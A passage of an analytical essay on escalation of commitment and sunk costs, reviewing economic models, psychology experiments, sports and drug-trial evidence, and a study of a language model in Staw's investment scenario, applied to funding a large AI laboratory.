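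The same discipline also discourages slow but worthwhile projects. In a fuller version of the model, capable entrepreneurs can choose between quick projects with modest profits and slow ones with high profits. Entrepreneurs choose quick projects when banks are small, because they cannot count on continued finance, and slow ones when banks are large. The profits from the slow projects then outweigh what the large banks lose on bad projects. A threshold commitment resembles these slow, profitable projects. Many small funders would find it easier to stop a bad AI laboratory, but they might also never finish a good one.

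*Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin 1996) reviews other ways a budget can become soft. One is to give the sponsor a say in whether funding continues. Suppose finishing a project costs the funder 6 and returns only 5, so a funder deciding alone would stop. If the sponsor can veto stopping, and completion is worth 2 to the sponsor, the funder would have to pay the sponsor 2 to agree to stop. Finishing loses only 1, so the funder finishes. A country that hosts an international laboratory and votes on its budget would be in a similar position to this sponsor.

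Monopoly can have a similar effect. A sole supplier may neglect to cut its costs because it expects a subsidy that could be worth more to it than the savings. If several suppliers could do the work, none could rely on a rescue.

How serious this problem is depends on when the money is spent. If the first example had cost 6 in the first stage and 10 in the second, the funder would have stopped halfway, because finishing would have cost 10 and returned only 8. Large early purchases, such as a computing cluster, therefore make a budget softer. Resale value makes it harder, because the funder may gain more by selling the assets than by finishing the project.

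A funder that deals with many sponsors could refuse a few second payments and earn a reputation for toughness, which might deter sponsors of slow projects. Maskin concedes that his models assume this will not work and do not explain why. A government that plans to fund only one giant laboratory, however, would have little chance to build such a reputation.

### Managers who protect their reputations

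In the models described so far, the funder continues because finishing is worth the remaining cost. In reputation models, the project continues even when stopping would be better, because the person in charge has private reasons to persist.

*Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) models a manager who must choose between two projects. Talented managers are more likely to see in advance which project suits the conditions. Managers who don't see this in advance find out only after work has begun, and those who chose wrongly would then earn more by switching. But future employers can see the switch, and they infer that the manager did not foresee the problem.

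Suppose half of all managers are talented. Talented managers see the right choice in time 80% of the time, and the rest only 40% of the time. A manager who does not see it guesses, and half the guesses are wrong. If everyone who guesses wrong switches, an employer should put the chance that a manager is talented at 25% for one who switches and about 56% for one who does not. A manager who has guessed wrong can therefore keep the employer's estimate about 31 percentage points higher by persisting, and will do so if that is worth more in future pay than the switch would earn now.

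Employers may realise that some managers persist with bad projects. Persisting then impresses them less, but it still looks better than switching. In the model, the manager owns the firm and bears the whole cost of persisting. A salaried director of a public programme bears very little of it, which presumably makes persisting more tempting.

The temptation disappears if employers have the same information as the manager, because they then learn nothing new from a switch. It is also weak when the manager's reputation is already settled, or when talent makes little difference to later pay. Experiments in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) support the emphasis on private information, which was a key factor in when escalation occurred.

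Kanodia and colleagues also sketch a longer version of their model, in which a manager who discovers a mistake late looks worse than one who discovers it early. Managers would then switch away from a project when they had spent little on it and persist when they had spent a lot. This would look to an outsider like the sunk cost effect, although the managers cared only about their reputations.

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, the manager exaggerates the importance of new private information and changes course too readily. Later, the manager becomes too conservative and will not change an investment even when new information calls for it.

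Why a manager continues a failing project for too long also depends on how they learn that it is failing. *Experimenting with Career Concerns* (Halac and Kremer, 2016) compares bank loans, where managers learn from bad news (a default), with technological innovation, where they learn from good news (a breakthrough). In both cases, a manager who cares about reputation quits too late. With loans, the market's confidence grows as the manager continues, until quitting would damage the manager's reputation so much that they keep even a loan they know is bad. With innovation, the manager grows more pessimistic as time passes without a breakthrough, but delays admitting it.

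In this model, publishing an imperfect outside assessment of a project's quality at the start always helps with innovation but can worsen the delay for loans, because a favourable assessment raises the reputation that a manager stands to lose. An alignment programme is probably closer to the innovation case, since failure would mostly mean a lack of results. That is a reason to have outsiders assess its prospects before it begins, even if they cannot do so very accurately.

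### When past spending is a good reason to continue

Past spending can be evidence about the future, even though the standard rule is to ignore sunk costs. The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon made this argument in a 2007 paper, which the online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes. They point out that spending is uninformative only if the chance of success stays exactly constant as work goes on, which is a special case.

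Suppose a research laboratory knows that one of ten methods must work, and it tries one a year. The chance that the next method works is 10% at first, 20% after five failures and 100% after nine, so past spending is a good reason to continue. Suppose instead that the problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and that if it is, each year of work has a 20% chance of finding the solution. After five years without success, the chance that a solution exists has fallen to about 25%. The chance of finding it in the coming year has fallen from 10% to about 5%, so the five years of spending are a reason to stop.

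McAfee and colleagues give two further reasons to persist. A large loss may show that a project's results are more variable than expected, and variability can be valuable to a funder who is free to quit later. People with limited time also have fewer years to make up for the effort of learning a new project.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* adds that people tend to be too optimistic about new projects. Someone who always switched to the most attractive option might never finish anything, because a new idea usually looks better than one whose problems are already known. Suppose a half-built line needs another 100 and planners estimate a new line at 80. The new line looks cheaper, but if its estimate grows by 60%, the average for a Swedish project, it will cost 128. A funder should correct the newer estimate before comparing the two.

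All these arguments treat past spending as a clue to future costs and benefits. One way to test them in a given case is to ask whether a newcomer who had spent nothing but knew everything the funder knows would take over the project and continue it. If so, the funder has a good forward-looking reason to continue, but if only the original funder would do so, the decision has some other explanation.

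Mother mice defend larger litters more fiercely, either because they have invested more in them or because they have more to lose. In a similar test described in the essay, Dario Maestripieri and Enrico Alleva removed four pups from some litters of eight shortly before a male intruder arrived. The mothers defended the remaining four no more fiercely than mothers who had raised only four from birth, so their past investment made no difference.

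Two philosophers defend people who would fail the newcomer test. Thomas Kelly argues that a later action can determine whether an earlier sacrifice was in vain, and that people can reasonably care about this. Ryan Doody argues that people can reasonably want to tell a flattering story about their lives, and that abandoning a project may spoil that story by exposing an earlier mistake.

These reasons are plausible for someone who wants to finish a novel after ten years of work, but much weaker for public projects. Doody's reason, applied to an official, is the motive in the reputation models, where the official gets a flattering story at public expense. Kelly's reason applies better, because citizens may share a wish to redeem what they have given up. But satisfying that wish is a benefit like any other, and a government should ask how much citizens would pay for it.

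### Collingridge on inflexible technology

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought it more useful to ask how easily people can correct a mistake than how to avoid one. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

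In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge argued that four features make mistakes in some technologies much harder to discover and correct. If each unit is large, few are built, and builders get few chances to learn from one before starting the next. With a long lead time, years pass before anyone finds out whether the decision was right, and conditions may have changed by then. If capital costs are heavy, the owner has spent most of the money before the first results arrive. And if the technology depends on special infrastructure, correcting it means changing the infrastructure too.

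These features reinforce each other. A nuclear reactor has all of them to a much greater degree than a solar farm. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose errors show up quickly and cost little to correct, even if a larger alternative looks more efficient.

The poor cost record of reactors and the good record of solar farms are consistent with this, though they do not show which of the four features is responsible. Eliasson's account of Swedish railways supports the point about infrastructure. Once a line is in the national plan, towns and companies plan housing and factories around it, so cancelling the line would disrupt those plans. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation the project needs can also demand expensive additions, because they know the government is unlikely to abandon the project.

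A large AI laboratory would have some of these features, since it would need a lot of capital and a large power supply. But its chips would have resale value, and its researchers could change methods without rebuilding the site. A treaty that fixed the laboratory's research plan for a decade would reduce that flexibility.

Collingridge's advice amounts to not making true threshold commitments, because no small version of one would deliver the benefit. Whether that is too cautious depends on what a funder could learn from a smaller first step and what would be lost by delaying.

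### The value of deciding in two stages

Suppose a programme costs 100 and has a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 260 and failure is worth nothing. A government that commits the full sum at the start gains 30 on average (0.5 × 260 − 100).

Now suppose it can first spend 20 on a pilot that reveals whether the programme will work. Completing the programme afterwards costs 90, so splitting the work adds 10 to the total. If the pilot succeeds, the government pays the 90 and gets 260. If it fails, the government stops. The average gain is

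−20 + 0.5 × (260 − 90) = 65

Deciding in two stages is therefore worth an extra 35 on average. Half the time the government saves the 80 it would have wasted on a failure, and half the time it pays an extra 10 for a success.

The pilot's advantage depends on the government being willing to stop. If it completes the programme whatever the pilot shows, the average gain is 20, less than from committing everything at the start. Swedish transport projects have to pass three government decisions before construction begins, but Eliasson found that each four-yearly revision of the plan usually drops a few projects at most, and often none. Decision points that stop so few projects take up time and money and save very little.

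The pilot also has to be accurate. If its result is right only 80% of the time, the government will sometimes abandon a good programme and sometimes complete a bad one, and the average gain falls to 39. Below about 73% accuracy, committing at the start is better than running the pilot. This is a serious problem for threshold commitments, because if a system's value appears only at full scale, a small trial may be little better than chance at predicting it.

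Delay can also remove the pilot's advantage. If a competitor advances during the pilot and a success is then worth only 190 instead of 260, both approaches are worth 30. Any larger loss makes waiting the worse choice. On these numbers, supporters of a large AI laboratory who say there is no time for a pilot are therefore claiming that the delay would destroy more than a quarter of the value of success.

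## Experiments on sunk costs and personal responsibility

Managers in the reputation models persist because it helps their careers. Psychologists have asked whether people also persist when they gain nothing by it, and have focused on two possible causes. People may feel responsible for the original decision and want to prove it right. They may also feel that stopping would waste the money already spent. These causes often occur together, but a change of government can separate them. A new minister who inherits a half-built railway did not choose to build it, but may still feel that cancelling it would waste the money spent.

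### Responsibility for the first decision

Barry Staw tested the effect of responsibility in 1976 on 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) describe and repeat his design in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. Each student read about a company with falling profits and played one of its financial executives. In the scenario, the company had an extra $10 million for research and development in 1967, all of which had to go to either its consumer products or its industrial products division. About half the students made this choice themselves, using ten years of sales and earnings figures. The others learned that another executive had already made it.

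The case then moved forward five years. Some students saw figures showing that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other had made deeper losses, and the rest saw the reverse. Everyone then had another $20 million to split between the divisions as they liked. Staw measured commitment by how much of this money went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money, or about $13.0 million, into their original division after bad results, but only 46.0%, or $9.2 million, after good ones. Staw's published test statistics imply that, if the four groups were equal in size, students who had inherited the choice put in about $9.5 million after bad results and $8.4 million after good ones. Responsibility therefore added about $3.5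 million when the first choice had gone badly and less than $1 million when it had gone well. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people invest more in a failing choice to show that it was right.

Armstrong and colleagues object that the students could not have known which split was best. The case gave past profits but not what another million would earn in either division, so a student could reasonably have favoured either one. A struggling division might, for example, have needed the money more. Staw's experiment therefore showed a difference in people's decisions without showing that those decisions were bad.

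Comparing students who chose a division with students who inherited the choice avoids part of this objection, because both groups saw the same figures. But students who chose consumer products presumably thought that division had better prospects, while many of those who inherited the same choice would have picked the other one. Some of the extra money given by the students who chose may therefore reflect an honest opinion about the divisions rather than a wish to save face.

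### Attempts to repeat Staw's result

Staw and others soon reported successful replications and extensions. Armstrong and colleagues cite one exception from the 1980s, in which 96 people made the first choice, received bad news and reinvested an average of 46%, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment. By the early 1990s many researchers took the effect for granted, but later results have been much weaker.

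Armstrong and colleagues then ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, all of whom made the first choice themselves. They used Staw's figures but changed the subject of the investment from research to advertising or product design. On average, students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones. In five of the seven comparisons, they reinvested slightly less after bad results. In the last experiment, 61% of the students said they would have liked more information, which supports the objection to the original case.

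Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), analysed data from 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more money to the division with better results, whoever had made the first choice. Scores on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking did not predict who would escalate. The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. However, Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down why they had chosen their division. They thought this step mixed the effect of responsibility with that of remembering the case better, but writing down a reason may also help make people feel responsible. They also included no attention checks, so they could only remove people who had finished suspiciously fast or slowly.

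The 2025 replication by Dhanda and colleagues is the most informative, because it followed Staw's materials closely and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. They recruited 400 Americans online. The average sums that went to the original division were:

| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw: the participant | $13.0m | $9.2m |
| Staw: someone else | about $9.5m | about $8.4m |
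| Dhanda and colleagues: the participant | $8.4m | $11.5m |
| Dhanda and colleagues: someone else | $7.0m | $9.0m |

Responsibility again increased funding, and its overall effect was only slightly smaller than in 1976. But people now gave more to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly, the reverse of the 1976 result. Responsibility added less after bad results ($1.4 million) than after good ones ($2.5 million), although that difference could be chance.

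Dhanda and colleagues interpret the effect of responsibility as support for self-justification, but it seems more likely to reflect a lasting preference for the division one picked. Self-justification should operate mainly after failure, as it appeared to in Staw's data, because someone whose choice has succeeded has nothing to justify. A lasting preference would also operate after success, as the effect did in the replication. An official with such a preference would still overfund a favourite project, but bad news would reduce the funding.

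In a second test in the same article, Dhanda and colleagues found no effect of responsibility. They asked 568 people to imagine a $10 bet that a bus would arrive soon. Some imagined that they had made the bet themselves and others that they had taken it over from a friend, but the two groups were about equally willing to continue it.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Białek and colleagues cite a study in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites research in which managers gave inflated ratings to employees they had hired themselves. This research is closer to real working life than experiments about an imaginary company, but an honest preference for those employees would explain the ratings about as well as self-justification does.

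### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer ran ten experiments on how past spending affects decisions, most of them short questionnaires for students. In the best known, participants imagined running an airline company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar and was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 participants, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing their own plane. In a second group, only 10 of 60 (17%) said they would spend $1 million on the same idea when the company had not yet started.

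People in the second group might have doubted that $1 million could buy a decent plane. Arkes and Blumer therefore repeated the question with a price of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But neither version fully matches the original. The first group could get a $10 million plane by paying another $1 million. The second group was offered a $1 million plane for $1 million, and the third was offered a $10 million plane for the full $10 million. Someone who thought the finished plane would bring in $2 million could sensibly agree in the first case and refuse in the others. A better comparison would ask a newcomer to pay the last $1 million for a plane that was already 90% complete.

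Other results suggest that this flaw does not explain the whole difference. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average estimate was 41% for the nearly finished project and 34% for the new one. Past spending seems to have made people a little more optimistic, but seven points is small compared with the difference between 85% and 17%.

They also asked the question about a company called Acme, so participants were judging someone else's project. The share in favour of finishing it fell to 64%, still far above the 5% who would have started it. Being in charge may therefore strengthen the effect, but people respond to past spending even when they had no part in it.

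A similar question about skiing is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants imagined buying a $100 ticket for a trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more, then discovering that both were for the same weekend. Just over half chose Michigan. But in a later version, participants had won a free trip to either destination, and again just over half chose the one worth $100. Since they had paid for neither, they may have been drawn to the higher price. When Arkes and Blumer put the original question to another 181 students, only a third chose Michigan. Students who had taken economics were no less likely to choose it than the rest.

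In a theatre experiment with real purchases, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre the full $15, $13 or $8. They excluded six people who had come as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not significant.

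This result is thin evidence that sunk costs affect real behaviour, though researchers often cite it as proof. The differences in the first half of the season are significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. People who had paid $8 also went about as often as those who had paid $13, although their sunk cost was much lower. This would make sense if a discount of any size led buyers to think less of the plays.

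Arkes and Blumer explain their results with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses, in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size. An owner has spent 100 on a project and can spend another 44 for a 20% chance of getting all 144 back. The expected return is about 29, which is less than 44, so this is a bad investment. But if the owner stops, the loss of 100 is certain and the pain is 10. If the owner continues, there is an 80% chance of losing 144, so the average pain is 0.8 × √144, or 9.6. This is less than 10, so the owner continues.

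A newcomer with the same opportunity would have an 80% chance of losing 44 and a 20% chance of gaining 100. The average pain would be about 5.3 and the average pleasure 2, so the newcomer would refuse. Once the owner had accepted the first 100 as gone, they would refuse too, because losing another 44 would hurt them as much as it would hurt the newcomer.

Arkes and Blumer think people find this acceptance difficult because they do not want to appear wasteful. In one of their questions, the owner of a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. It was faster than the owner's press and cost half as much to run. If the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% of participants would buy the press, but if it had just spent the $200,000 on a press of its own, only 53% would. The same reluctance could lead a laboratory that had just bought a computing cluster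 to turn down a much better one.

The wider literature mostly supports an effect of past spending on escalation. The study of repeated investment choices cites a review of more than 160 studies that found strong evidence of a link. However, the effect may not extend to every kind of sunk cost. Bogdanov (2026) notes that several direct replications failed to find it for mental effort.

### Why observers may reward persistence

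Most of this research treats the decision maker as someone working alone from a set of figures. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Dustin Sleesman and three colleagues concluded that researchers had emphasised psychological and project-related causes over social and structural ones. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) examined one of the social causes in *Staying the Course*. They got the idea from experienced executives in their classes, who insisted that abandoning a commitment has political costs, especially in diplomacy.

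Their first experiment used a scenario like the aircraft one. A chief executive has completed 90% of a product when a competitor launches a better one. Half of the 429 participants read that the executive finished the product anyway, and the others read that the executive stopped. The first group rated the executive higher on integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in perceived ability was half as large and could have been due to chance.

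In the second experiment, 602 participants played a trust game with small sums of real money. A participant could send any part of a cash allowance to another player. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the other player then decided how much to return. Before sending anything, participants learned whether the other player, who was fictitious, had chosen to finish the failing product. They sent 60% of their money to players who had finished it and 47% to players who had stopped, which Dorison and colleagues report as a 29% difference.

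The trust was partly justified. In a third experiment with 1,589 people, those who chose to finish the product returned about 35% of the tripled money, and those who stopped returned about 31%. A participant who sent a dollar would have got back about $1.05 from the first group and $0.93 from the second. People were equally likely to finish the product whether or not anyone would see their decision. They may have learned a general habit of keeping commitments, or they may not have expected to lose any trust by stopping.

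Umphres (2020) found that observers also rated people who continued as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. When nobody had invested anything beforehand, the ratings reversed. Observers were therefore rewarding people for standing by an earlier investment, not just for spending money.

Observers in these experiments knew about the better competing product and still trusted the person who carried on. This differs from the reputation models, in which the temptation to persist disappears once employers know everything the manager knows. Publishing bad news about a project might not be enough, then, to make stopping safe for the minister in charge. Georgetown University describes later research in which leaders could keep people's trust by publicly stating in advance what would make them change course.

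The experiments probably overstate how much a minister would gain by persisting. Observers in the trust game lost nothing if a fictional company made a product nobody wanted, whereas a minister who persisted would face years of headlines about the extra cost.

### Language models as investors and advisers

Governments that use AI systems to review projects will want to know whether these systems have the same tendencies. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials based on Staw's case with o4-mini, an OpenAI language model released in April 2025 and since superseded.

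In the version closest to the original, the model showed no sign of escalation. When it had chosen the division itself, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million after bad results and $14.41 million after good ones. When a predecessor had made the choice, the averages were $5.18 million and $14.19 million. The model's decisions followed the results much more closely than people's did, and it invested slightly less in a failing division when it was responsible for the choice. But Staw's experiment is famous, and Barkett and colleagues kept its dates and its two divisions, so the model had probably learned from its training data that reinvesting in this case is the classic mistake.

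The model also advised an executive who planned to reinvest in a failing division, and it supported the plan in none of 500 trials. That appears to be good advice, but the model may have been reluctant to endorse reinvestment whatever the results. It supported only 5.6% of plans to reinvest in a division that had recovered.

In another experiment, two copies of the model exchanged messages before deciding. Barkett and colleagues counted 99.2% of the decisions as escalation when the copies were equals, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. However, the reported figures are inconsistent. They report that the average share going to consumer products was 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, which would make about 73% overall, but they give the overall average as 48.7%. The result would be worrying for anyone who relies on several AI systems to check each other,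 but it deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive had stock options that depended on the division, was going through a divorce and was paying a child's university fees. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. Barkett and colleagues did not run a version without these pressures, so the effect of the pressures is unknown. The stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to favour the division, so the model may have been playing its part accurately.

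These results are a poor guide to how current models would behave, but they suggest a precaution for anyone who asks an AI system whether to continue a project. The user can first describe only the remaining costs, the expected benefits and what the work has revealed, without mentioning who started the project or how much they have spent. The user can then add the history and ask again in a new conversation. If the recommendation changes consistently over several attempts, the history is influencing it. This version of the newcomer test is hard to apply to human advisers, who cannot forget a project's history on request.

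The precaution would not help if the project's sponsor controlled the system. An AI system instructed by a laboratory to defend the laboratory's programme would be in much the same position as the finance executive.

### From individual choices to governments

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers who answered one question about an imaginary company and had nothing at stake. Their answers may not predict their own behaviour. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical questions and the opposite effect in a task that required actual decisions. They also cite evidence that the effect can occur with real stakes, as in penny auctions, where every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the item.

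Governments also decide repeatedly, because a large programme usually needs a new budget every year, whereas most experiments include only one decision to continue. Armstrong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people escalated at first but stopped after repeated bad news. If governments behave the same way, annual reviews would eventually stop many failing projects, although perhaps not before most of the money in a threshold commitment had gone on equipment.

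Experience with similar decisions may also reduce escalation. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan studied a working organisation instead of a classroom, and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who had not made the first one. Armstrong and colleagues report that the study found no escalation bias, and that Barton and colleagues thought this might be because the decision, about selling expenses, was familiar. Almost nobody would have similar experience of deciding whether to continue a multibillion-dollar AI laboratory.

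Whether escalation comes from responsibility or past spending matters most when a project's leadership changes. If responsibility were the main cause, an election or a new director would often be enough to end a failing project. The experiments more strongly support past spending as a cause, and a new leader inherits that spending along with the project. In the question about Acme, most people who had never worked for the company still wanted it to finish the plane.

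Politicians expect arguments about past spending to persuade people. In 1981, when the US Congress debated whether to keep funding the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the American South, Senator Sasser argued that stopping so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". Arkes and Blumer, who quote him, acknowledge that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but even a politician with another motive has to choose an argument that will work in public.

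Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to take advantage of this by starting construction on new plants before opponents could organise a challenge to their licences. By the time they did, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". The plan could work even on officials who ignored sunk costs, since a half-built plant may be worth finishing.

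## Large samples of decisions to stop, from drug trials to international organisations

Experimenters can vary how much an imaginary company has spent and keep everything else the same. Real organisations usually spend most on the projects they expect to do best, so their persistence with expensive projects may reflect good judgement rather than escalation. To detect escalation in real decisions, researchers have to measure a project's prospects separately from its past cost, or find cases in which chance changed the cost.

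### Basketball players and acquired companies

Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, looked for such evidence in professional sport by testing whether National Basketball Association (NBA) teams kept using players because they had given up a lot to get them. Teams take turns picking new players in an annual draft, and a team that uses an early turn on one player can't use it on another. After a season or two, detailed statistics show how good each player is, so a coach who wants to win should then ignore how early the team picked them.

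Coaches did seem to give more time on court to players drafted earlier. Among players from the 1980 to 1986 drafts, those picked one place earlier played about 23 more minutes in their second season and 14 more in their fifth, after allowing for performance and injuries. The difference between the first pick and the twenty-ninth is 638 minutes in the second season, and players rarely play more than 3,000 minutes in a season.

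But draft order is also evidence of ability. If two players had the same statistics last season, the one scouts rated more highly may still be the better prospect. The weakest teams also tend to pick first, so early picks face less competition for a place.

Camerer and Weber (1999), in *The econometrics and behavioral economics of escalation of commitment*, tested these explanations on 229 players from later drafts. They added the quality of each player's substitutes and a television analyst's pre-draft ranking of the players to the analysis. They also used draft order to help predict each player's performance, then checked whether draft order still affected playing time after allowing for that prediction. It did, but the effect was about half as large, at 14 minutes per place in the second season, and by the fourth season it could have been due to chance.

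Slow learning could explain the remaining effect. The team that picks a player is often the one that rates the player most highly, which is the winner's curse again. A coach who corrected this optimism gradually would overuse early picks for a few seasons, even without caring what the team had given up to get them. Camerer and Weber also reasoned that a team's attachment to its own pick should disappear when the player changes teams, but they found little sign of this. That result fits optimism or hidden information somewhat better than escalation.

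Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, studied 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005. First-round picks received guaranteed three-year contracts, while second-round picks usually did not. The last players picked in the first round and the first picked in the second should be about equally good, so a sudden drop in playing time between them would suggest that the contracts mattered. There was no such drop. Leeds and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that it contradicts Staw and Hoang's, because a test for a sudden change at one point in the draft can't detect an attachment that grows gradually from the last pick to the first. The sample also left out players who never reached 500 minutes in a season, some of whom may have been second-round picks whose teams gave up on them early.

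The same method does find a sunk-cost effect in American football. Keefer (2017), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League*, compared players drafted late in the first round with those drafted early in the second. The first-round players were paid more but were no more productive. For players near the line between the rounds, a 10% higher salary-cap value led to 2.7 more games started. Keefer (2021), in *Did the 2011 Change to NFL Rookie Compensation Alter How Sunk Costs Affect Utilization?*, found an effect of similar size under new pay rules, but it did not last beyond a player's first season.

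Sport therefore offers some evidence of a sunk cost effect that fades within a few seasons. Coaches also get new evidence about their players at every game and can bench one without closing anything down. The director of a research laboratory may wait years for equally clear evidence.

Mergers provide a better test, because chance sometimes changes the price after the buyer has committed to the deal. If a buyer has agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares and the stock market rises before the deal closes, the buyer pays more in dollars for the same business. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* (2025) compared American acquisitions from the same year that had different market movements between agreement and closing. Buyers with a price change at the 75th percentile later sold the business at a rate 8 to 9% lower than buyers at the 25th percentile. For example, a rate of 20 businesses in 100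 would fall to about 18.

Market movements might also have changed the businesses' prospects, but Guenzel found that they had no effect in deals that fixed the price in dollars. This makes sunk costs the most convincing explanation. The sunk cost effect was weaker in companies that were short of money. It also shrank by 30 to 50% after the chief executive who had made the acquisition left, so a new leader seems to weaken the attachment but not remove it.

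### Drug companies with only one candidate

Drug development has formal points at which a company must decide whether to continue. Phase I trials mostly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials test whether it seems to work, and Phase III trials test it on far more patients. In one sample of drugs from the 1980s and 1990s, Phase I cost about $15 million on average, Phase II $24 million and Phase III $86 million, in 2000 prices.

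Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied what companies did after Phase I with 235 cancer drugs. In their model, a company that wants to maximise its value should start Phase II if

pX − I ≥ A

where p is the chance of success, X is what success would be worth, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping. A manager who would lose a job or specialised knowledge by stopping adds a private benefit, b, to the left-hand side.

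Suppose the trial costs 24, success is worth 200, and an abandoned drug is worth nothing. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 12%. A manager who personally gains 8 from continuing will go ahead at any chance above 8%. A manager at a large company with many drugs may enjoy running trials just as much, but can stop one and run another. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore expected small companies with one or two drugs to continue too often, especially if they had plenty of cash and did not need to persuade new investors.

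They classified companies with revenue of $30 million or less as "early stage" and the rest as mature. The results were:

| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Started Phase II within two years | Of those, started Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Early stage, cash under $30 million | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Early stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

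Early-stage companies also had worse results in Phase II, where tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% for mature companies.

Guedj and Scharfstein found little support for the innocent explanation that early-stage companies were taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and the few that early-stage companies launched sold less, averaging $13 million in the first year compared with $100 million for the other group's.

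However, a lower standard for starting Phase II cannot explain the whole pattern. It would let more weak drugs through without removing any good ones, so if the companies had begun with equally good drugs, those with the lowest standard should have got at least as large a share of their original drugs to Phase III. The cash-rich early-stage companies got 1 of 41 there, or 2%, compared with 16% for mature companies. Their drugs were probably worse from the start, or they were unlucky. Worse drugs would make their eagerness to continue more suspicious, but it would then be wrong to blame all the later failures on that eagerness. Managers who sincerely overrated their only drug would behave just as managers protecting their jobs would, and the model's b covers both.

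Nearly two-thirds of the early-stage companies' drugs were being developed in an alliance at Phase I, often with a large company that helped to pay for the trials. These drugs were about as likely to move to Phase II as those an early-stage company was developing alone, so sharing the cost is evidently not enough to make a partner stop a weak project. This matters for proposals for international AI laboratories, since several governments could pay for a laboratory without any of them checking it closely.

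A single-purpose laboratory with several years of funding in hand would resemble the cash-rich companies in the table. Its director would have nothing else to work on if the main programme failed, and would not need to ask for money until the reserve ran out. Long-term funding has advantages for research, but it removes an occasion for someone to ask whether the work should continue.

### Delayed trials

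A company may also continue because a trial has already taken longer than planned. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) covers more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that US companies began between 1985 and 2019. Companies file an expected completion date for each trial, so Guenzel and Liu could measure how late each phase finished. The average delay was almost a year.

Companies were less likely to abandon drugs after longer delays. A delay one standard deviation longer reduced the chance of termination by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 31%.

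Guenzel and Liu found no link between delays and independent ratings of drug quality or sales forecasts, which suggests that companies were not simply taking longer over better drugs. They also looked at delays that occurred because hospitals had become busier with other trials since the start. These delays had a similar effect, even though how busy a hospital is has nothing to do with whether a drug works. Because the analysis starts from phases that companies completed, it could still miss weak projects that they dropped during a long delay. That would make the remaining projects look unusually promising, but the quality ratings show no sign of this.

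The effect was twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge throughout the phase. It was also stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. This fits the reputation models, because investors might take cancellation as bad news. A lack of other drugs did not explain the effect, so large companies can escalate too.

Companies with delayed trials started fewer new projects, particularly for other diseases, and this harm from persistence would not appear in any project's accounts. But among drugs for diseases with few existing treatments, delays increased the chance that a drug reached the market, and Guenzel and Liu found no statistically significant increase in harmful side effects from the extra approvals. A company can therefore continue a project for a bad reason and still do some good, particularly if the market would otherwise neglect the problem.

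### Investors and public funders who can stop

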